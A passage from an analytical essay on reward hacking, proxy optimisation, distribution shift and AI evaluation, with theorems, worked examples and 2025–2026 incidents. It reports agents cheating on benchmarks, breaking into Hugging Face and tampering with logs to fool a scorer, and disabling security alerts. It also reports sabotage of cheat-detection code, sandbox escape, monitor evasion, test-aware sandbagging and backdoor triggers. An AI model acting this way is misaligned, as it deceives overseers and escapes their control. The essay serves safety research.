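where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the log-probability loss on the recorded choices. If judges choose A in 75 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when r(A) exceeds r(B) by ln 3, or about 1.1. If they choose A every time, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the fitted difference depends on when training stops.

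Even unlimited comparisons leave much about the true reward undetermined. The formula uses only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt, so scores of 2 and 1 fit exactly as well as scores of −8 and −9. This does no harm in training, where adding the same constant to every score for a prompt only shifts the baseline. But it means a reward model's score can't show whether an answer is acceptable or merely the better of two bad ones.

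The scale of the rewards depends on how consistently judges choose. If careful judges pick the better answer 95% of the time and hurried judges pick it 73% of the time, the reward difference between the same two answers will be about three times as large when learned from the careful judges' data. Tripling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as cutting the KL penalty to a third. The size of a reward difference also doesn't measure how much the choice matters, since judges may agree as firmly about a spelling mistake as about a dangerous instruction.

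Disagreement between people causes a similar problem. If 60% of judges always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the fitted reward difference is about 0.4, the same as if every judge slightly preferred A. When an agent acts over many steps, judges compare whole sequences of actions, and many ways of dividing the total reward among the steps fit the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that if a reward function ranks two sequences wrongly, either raising the reward of the better one or lowering the reward of the worse one can correct the ranking.

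The network's implicit bias determines the score for answers unlike any that judges compared. Mistakes that all judges share, like the one about the claw and the ball, stay in the fitted reward.

### How a small error grows

Let e(y) be the proxy reward of output y minus its true reward. Suppose developers have checked a sample of the reference policy's outputs and found a root-mean-square error of 0.05. Let L(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of output y. An average over the new policy π's outputs equals an average over the reference policy π_ref's outputs with each output weighted by L. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from the same reweighting in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

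By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

average |e| under π ≤ √(E_ref[L²]) · √(E_ref[e²])

L is the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the new policy makes no output more than C times as likely, L is at most C, so L² is at most C·L. Since L averages 1 under the reference policy, E_ref[L²] is at most C. The average error under the new policy is therefore at most √C times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. If C = 100 and that root-mean-square error is 0.05, the bound is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

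The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the proxy overrates 1% of the reference policy's outputs by 0.5 and scores the rest correctly. The root-mean-square error is then √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05. A policy that produces only the overrated outputs makes each of them 100 times likelier, and its average error is 0.5. A policy that changed for reasons unrelated to the errors would rarely have such a large average error, but training favours outputs with high proxy scores, which include the overrated ones.

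Stronger optimisation weakens the guarantee because it allows larger values of C. The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With n = 400 the bound reaches 1, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

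For the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, C can be as large as e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Halving β squares this maximum. The resulting bound on the error is about 0.14 for β = 0.5, 0.61 for β = 0.2 and 7.4 for β = 0.1. Developers can bring C back to 1 by collecting new judgements on the new policy's outputs, but further training raises it again.

The bound also becomes useless when training teaches a policy to do something the reference policy almost never did. If the reference policy gave an answer once in a million attempts and the trained policy gives it half the time, C is at least 500,000 and the bound is at least 35, whether the answer is a correct proof or an exploit.

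### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is almost impossible to find a proxy whose optimisation could never hurt the target. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that one scores strictly higher on the proxy and the other scores strictly higher on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

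In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can follow random policies. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns an average of 0.5 from both reward functions. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time earns an average of 0.4 from the proxy but 1.4 from the true reward.

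Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set of policies containing an open set, an unhackable proxy must be constant or rank every policy as the true reward does. In an open set, the action probabilities can all vary slightly and independently, apart from having to add up to 1. The result holds because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless the two reward functions agree up to a constant and a positive multiple, some small change in those frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The result still holds if only near-optimal policies count, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

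The definition of an unhackable proxy is so strict that failing it implies little. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards 1, 0.6 and 0. Compare always giving B with giving A 55% of the time and C otherwise, which averages 0.55 on both rewards. B scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. But a policy that fully optimises the proxy always gives A, which also has the highest true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but they also write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem doesn't imply that hackable rewards can't be safely optimised. Their advice to validate the trained policy before deploying it is still sensible.

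### Proxies that are only correlated

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the proxy has a positive correlation c with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy had. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the target is short commutes, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. Training on the proxy produced automated cars that blocked a motorway on-ramp, so that traffic already on the motorway went faster while the cars stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

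Their theorem uses the χ² divergence, which equals E_ref[L²] − 1. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under that policy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(1/c) · [g − √((1 − c²)χ²)]

The base policy must give some probability to everything the new policy does. Liu and colleagues instead find the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation, which gives the larger lower bound

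c·g − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − g²)

The second bound is higher, but both become positive at the same point, when g² exceeds (1 − c²)χ². The robust approach therefore certifies an improvement only for policies that the original theorem also certifies. Its advantages are the higher guarantee and, when developers train on it directly, a different choice of policy.

The table applies the second bound to best-of-n sampling to show how such a guarantee changes with optimisation. It assumes a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy that scores each answer by its percentile among the reference policy's answers. Gains are in standard deviations.

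| Answers sampled | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 1.68 | −0.81 |

The proxy gain levels off while the divergence keeps growing, so the guarantee is best at five samples. The true reward could still be higher at 64 samples, but a correlation of 0.9 no longer ensures it.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. The usual KL penalty uses only the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and under the base policy. If the new policy makes an output 1,000 times likelier and produces it 1% of the time, that output adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence but 10 to χ². They also apply the penalty to how often the policy reaches each state, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment,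 a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that penalties on action probabilities alone can't, in general, guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer but differ for agents.

In the diabetes simulation, the best penalties on actions left the true reward slightly below the base policy's, while the penalty on states and actions together raised it by about a third of its magnitude. The evidence that χ² beats KL for a language model is weak. The true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, a difference smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers with only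 a proxy could not identify. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and therefore true rewards for a sample of outputs.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than this method in five environments, which is expected because their method optimises the worst case. They also report higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. Their guarantee has the same gap as the original, because nothing constrains the reward in states that the reference policy never visits.

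### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) named this failure after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

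Suppose a policy copies the reference policy except that, with probability 10/t, it gives an output whose proxy reward exceeds t. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more for any large t. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) · ln( (10/t) / P_ref(U > t) )

If the tail probability is 1/t³, the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. With the exponential tail e^(−t), it stays near 10 for both. A heavy tail therefore allows an arbitrarily large proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. If the true reward V has a light tail, it stays near the reference policy's, because the optimised policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time.

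Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think training would more likely increase both reward and divergence. Their theorem doesn't apply when rewards are bounded, as with a checker that gives only 0 or 1. A bounded reward can still be wrong, but one rare output can't dominate the average reward.

Two open reward models were tested for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. A search for extreme inputs found one that scored only about 1.9 above the average, and the chat model would almost never produce it. A policy that gave this output 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Since the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, this is moderate evidence that these two models have light-tailed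 rewards, and little evidence about other models.

### Errors that do no harm

Large errors in the proxy can also be harmless. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(U/β), up to a constant. If the proxy U is the true reward V plus an error X, this factor is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When X and V are independent under the reference policy and both factors have finite averages, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V. The policy then achieves the same true reward as if it had optimised V directly with the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are also light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero.

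Independence is a stronger condition than the error averaging zero at every level of quality, and the weaker condition isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward V is normal with variance 1, and the proxy U adds noise of variance 4 only when V lies between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre outputs. As the threshold for U rises, the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because better outputs need less noise to pass. Their point still holds, because the average would have grown without limit if the noise had been independent of V.

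The claw example shows why independence is implausible for a human or AI grader. The outputs that such a grader overrates all look good without being good, and a network can learn during training to produce such outputs.

### True reward that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model to stand in for the target and trained smaller ones on its preferences. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, the stand-in's score eventually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, an effect called over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains the fall. But they can't rule out heavy tails in the models Gao and colleagues used.

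Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in their language-model experiment, which also used a larger reward model as the target. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Unrestricted training on the smaller reward model lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81. They didn't train on the larger model because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Experiments of this kind therefore measure the gap between two proxies, whose errors may be similar.

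Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with best-of-n sampling in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as n grew. In others, the proxy was misleading from the start, so the best choice was to keep the reference policy unchanged.

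In a more artificial test, they made the proxy equal to the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, a gentler selection rule beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50 onwards. With 50 samples, best-of-n selects an answer from the top 5% about 92% of the time, so an error in that small part of the distribution affects nearly every answer it returns.

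Khalaf and colleagues also claim to prove that, for any bounded true reward, the curve of average true reward has at most one interior turning point. The result covers best-of-n and some other families of policies with one adjustable parameter. A developer using best-of-n could then increase n until the average true reward stopped rising and know that no larger n would give a higher one.

The claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers in the bottom half of proxy scores and for those between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for the rest. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

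0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ

This is 0.55 for n = 1, 0.24 for n = 4, 0.91 for n = 80 and 0.37 for n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on a theorem about averages of a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That condition is reasonable for a proxy that fails only at its highest scores, but developers would need true rewards across the whole range of scores to check it. Without that check, an improvement up to n = 80 is no evidence about n = 1,000.

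### Repairing the reward

Most of the positive results so far rely on keeping the policy near the outputs that the proxy scores correctly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues change the proxy instead. They train a policy on a reward function that a person wrote, and judges compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They then use the comparisons to fit a correction to the reward, retrain the policy and repeat. The comparisons therefore include the behaviour that the current proxy favours, which is where the coverage bound is weakest.

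Several corrections can fit the same comparisons, so the method uses two penalties to choose among them. One keeps the correction small where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the other discourages changing the better sequence's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this suits typical cases of reward hacking, in which the original reward is too high for some unwanted behaviour. They weaken both penalties over time in case that assumption is wrong.

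A variant of the method with additional exploration provably has a total shortfall in true reward over training that matches that of an earlier preference-based method up to constants. The proof requires a finite set of states and actions and a true reward that is linear in known features, so it doesn't cover deep networks. In simulations that included the traffic and diabetes tasks, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

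The simulated judges in these experiments knew the true reward and made only the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula describes. The results are therefore evidence that repair works when people can recognise bad behaviour, but people who thought the claw was holding the ball would not have supplied the correction.

### Agents that study the scorer

Recent AI agents exploit scores in tests as well as in training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

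| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so counting cheating as success made the score measure something quite different from the intended ability. The figures don't show what caused the cheating, including whether the model learned it from a flawed training reward.

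In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents also tried to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, including by tampering with logs.

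This behaviour makes the theorems harder to apply for two reasons. An agent that learns how a scorer works can find high-scoring outputs that the reference policy would almost never produce, so the scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs gives no useful bound. The theorems also treat the proxy as a fixed function of what the agent does. If an agent can alter the records that a scorer reads, the function must also take the state of those records as an input. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state includes its effects. Developers would then have to specify and monitor every part of the system that can affect the score.

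## What average performance leaves unsaid about behaviour

The fourth claim in the first section, that good average performance means acceptable behaviour in particular situations, can be false even when the score measures exactly what its designers wanted and the trained model's average score is high. The model may meet situations unlike those in which its average was measured, and even in familiar situations it can have rare but serious failures despite a high average.

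### Error in a new setting

Bounds from held-out examples hold only if later examples come from the same source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error of a classifier that learns in one setting and works in another:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + Δ + λ

Both extra terms depend on the class of classifiers that training could have chosen from. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the inputs in the old setting and on some share in the new one. Δ is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of classifiers. λ is the lowest sum of old-setting error and new-setting error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

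The proof compares the trained classifier, h, with the classifier that achieves λ, g. In the new setting, h's error rate is at most g's error rate plus the rate at which h and g disagree. That disagreement rate is at most Δ higher than in the old setting, where it is at most the sum of their error rates, because h and g can disagree only if one of them is wrong. If h has an error rate of 2% in the old setting, g has 1% in each, and Δ is 5 percentage points, then h's error rate in the new setting is at most 1% + (2% + 1%) + 5% = 9%.

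Without data from the new setting, we can measure only h's error in the old one. Estimating Δ requires only unlabelled inputs from the new setting, but estimating λ also requires labels, because λ includes g's error there. Suppose the two settings have identical inputs but the right answer has changed for 30% of them, perhaps because a company has new rules about which requests to refuse. Δ is then zero, and no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the change. But λ is at least 30%, because any classifier is wrong about each of those inputs in one setting or the other.

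For large networks, Δ is hard to use even with plenty of data. Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If some classifier in the class can do this perfectly, Δ can reach 1 and the bound is vacuous. The theorem also adds a sampling-error term, which for a VC dimension of a billion is about 95 percentage points even with a trillion unlabelled inputs from each setting.

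Zhu and colleagues avoid Δ and λ by using labelled prompts from the new source when they test their compressed models in other domains. They leave environments that change between training and deployment, such as live online tools, to future work.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the copies were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, their average accuracy was about 20%, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A developer could not have used the ordinary test scores to tell which copy would do best on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification,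 because the training procedure determines the test score much more tightly than behaviour elsewhere.

A related failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. The reward was correct throughout, but in training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so running to the end earned exactly as much as looking for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, often missing the coin on the way.

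Varying the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels made this failure rarer, but someone has to suspect that the position matters before they can vary it. Average reward is a weak signal of the problem. If the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2% of the available reward.

Ambiguous instructions create the same problem for language models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. The two readings of the instruction lead to identical behaviour in any task without such alerts.

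More testing before release helps with failures that developers expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. This was sensible, but it depended on the first failures being tolerable.

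Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing can't give enough assurance about widely deployed general systems, and that researchers must study the internal structure behind a model's answers. To objections that such understanding may be unnecessary or unattainable, they reply that a shallow understanding is too risky for a powerful technology. This answers the first objection better than the second.

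### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one task can also change behaviour on apparently unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model eight selected questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example praising Nazi leaders or proposing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

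In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, and fine-tuning on equally insecure code did not cause broad misalignment. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the request implies about the answerer's intentions. In another variant, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model often gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the phrase was present but almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found little wrong.

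None of the theorems in the earlier sections predicted this, and most researchers don't seem to have predicted it either. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed AI safety researchers a list that mixed the real results with other possible ones, and those surveyed found the real ones highly surprising.

The theory can describe what happened using the tangent kernel. The kernel's entries linking coding requests to questions about politics are unlikely to be exactly zero, so training on the requests was likely to change the answers to the questions at least slightly. But finding the size or direction of the change requires a calculation on the actual model, and the kernel may itself change during fine-tuning.

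In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that implicit bias explains why fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and found that they could confine the misalignment to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes in other domains. The general solution reached a lower loss for an update of the same size, which resembles gradient descent's bias toward small-norm solutions in linear models. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the effect was known, and it took measurements to establish that the general solution had the lower loss.

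Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mainly at Anthropic, taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in real coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat, and 12% of the time in a separate test, it also tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating, although training had never rewarded sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the broader change in its behaviour, even though it continued to cheat.

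### Failures too rare to find by sampling

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. A model with failure rate p passes every test with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% at about that rate. A billion uses could therefore still include about 300,000 failures. Lowering that bound to three failures would take about a billion tests without a failure.

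The failure rate per task is higher for agents, because a single task can involve many actions. If each action independently has a 3 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a task of 1,000 actions has a 26% chance of at least one failure.

Targeted tests can be far more efficient than random ones, but it is hard to know which situations to target. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time in a situation that arises once in a million uses. Ten thousand randomly chosen uses have only a 1% chance of including that situation, while ten tests that recreate it have a 99.9% chance of exposing the problem.

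The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, has studied whether a model's internals could reveal how often it fails in rare cases. A simple example shows why this might be possible. Suppose a program fails whenever a 40-bit checksum of its input equals one particular value. Finding a failure by random testing would take about a trillion attempts, but someone who reads the code can calculate the failure rate without finding an input that triggers it.

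In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would produce a given unlikely token on inputs from a specified distribution. They measured the true rates with about four billion samples, and these rates ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no instances of the token.

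They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token likely, then corrects for having favoured them. An input that the search makes 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth as much.
- Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal state near its output and calculates how much of it would produce the token. One version splits each state into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Recombining the parts turns 65,000 samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

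Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is a mixed result for the original idea, because importance sampling fails if the search can't find inputs that trigger the output, as with the checksum. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about the internal state. Both also need a precise definition of the failure, which is easy to give for a single token but much harder for a harmful plan carried out over hundreds of actions.

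Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviours that no efficient testing can find.

### Tests that a model recognises

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It would fail only one test in 10,000 on average, and a series of 10,000 tests would have a 37% chance of containing no failures.

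Current models often recognise tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar real cases at OpenAI. The models had to respect warnings they came across while doing other work. Infobae reports that, depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

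The models did worse in the tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because many of them misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred the aim, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, where ignoring the inserted text would be right. Hsu and Arnesen also tested this explanation directly. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the right aim and fell substantially when it was told the wrong one. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, which relied on approximate matches between cases.

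A smaller experiment found an error in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one task, chosen because the added line had seemed especially revealing in earlier tests. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, although it had almost never cheated in most of peralice's purpose-built tests.

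Since the error can go either way, developers can't correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin. The distribution-shift bound is also too loose to help. A model's remarks about being tested act as a classifier that separates tests from real use. In Hsu and Arnesen's data, this classifier flags tests at least 33.5 percentage points more often than real cases, however the individual models' figures are paired. Comparing it with a classifier that never flags anything gives a Δ of at least 0.335, so the bound would allow the error rate in use to be more than 33 percentage points above the rate in tests.

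More realistic tests would reduce the gap, but the realism required keeps increasing. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found each generation of models to be better at detecting tests, and that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal even simulations built from real conversations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra also detected some tests of biological threats and in effect underperformed on them, deliberately or not. The mixed scores are consistent with that, but also with an ordinary lack of progress.

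### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps an audit to use more than a model's answers. They trained a model on invented documents that described 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it further to exploit many of these quirks and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks that this further training had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models and not just a list of habits.

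Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to find it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, questioned the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

The comparison suggests that access matters, but it involves very few teams. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents describing the quirks. An objective that arose unintentionally might leave no such documents to search.

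OpenAI uses adversarial audits alongside fixed tests and monitoring (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which get a lot of computation to search for failures, found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings prove that the failures exist. An audit that found nothing would be weaker evidence that a model has no such failures, because the probability that it would have caught a problem is unknown.

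### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI applied the idea to training, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

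*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) describes the technical measures, and *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) adds the rules for reviewing them. The table gives the kind of evidence each measure would need.

| Measure | What it should establish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training tasks, with penalties for exploits | Training doesn't reward known ways of cheating | Inspection by people and AI agents |
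| Graders that can't see the model's reasoning | Training doesn't directly reward harmless-looking reasoning | Partly the policy gradient formula |
| Thresholds for test awareness | Test results carry over to use | Tests |
| Repeated attacks on the sandbox | The model can't escape | Tests |
| Monitoring with high recall | Staff catch misbehaviour in time | Tests, with a statistical bound |
| Dissenting report and individual vetoes | Reviewers notice weak arguments | Judgement |

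The rule about graders is most closely linked to the theory of training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the policy gradient reinforces reasoning only to the extent that it leads to high-scoring answers. For any network, the formula has no term that favours reasoning for looking harmless. But reasoning and answers share parameters, so training a model to give harmless-looking answers could still affect how its reasoning looks.

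The theorem behind held-out tests applies to monitoring. If a monitor catches all 300 independent examples of misbehaviour, its miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for misbehaviour from the same source as the examples, and a model can learn to behave in ways that the monitor misses. thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

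Mathematicians can sometimes prove that software isolates a program correctly, but the proposal relies on having models attack the sandbox and fixing the flaws they find. Containment failed during training on 20 September, when a model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

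OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced safety cases as an internal process by November. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Several layers of protection can be much safer than one. Three layers that each fail independently in 1% of cases will all fail together in one case in a million, but if their failures all have the same cause, they will fail together in 1% of cases. A model that can distinguish its monitored actions from its unmonitored ones could make all the layers fail together, and testing each layer separately would not reveal this.

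OpenAI has also brought in Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for deception, for a four-month assessment described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

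A theory of training ought to help with the claim about incentives. Apollo will have access to training data and records of changes made during training, and could look for cases in which subversion earned a high reward. But MacDiarmid and colleagues' model attempted sabotage after training that had rewarded only cheating. Evidence that training never rewarded subversion would therefore not rule out that training had produced it.
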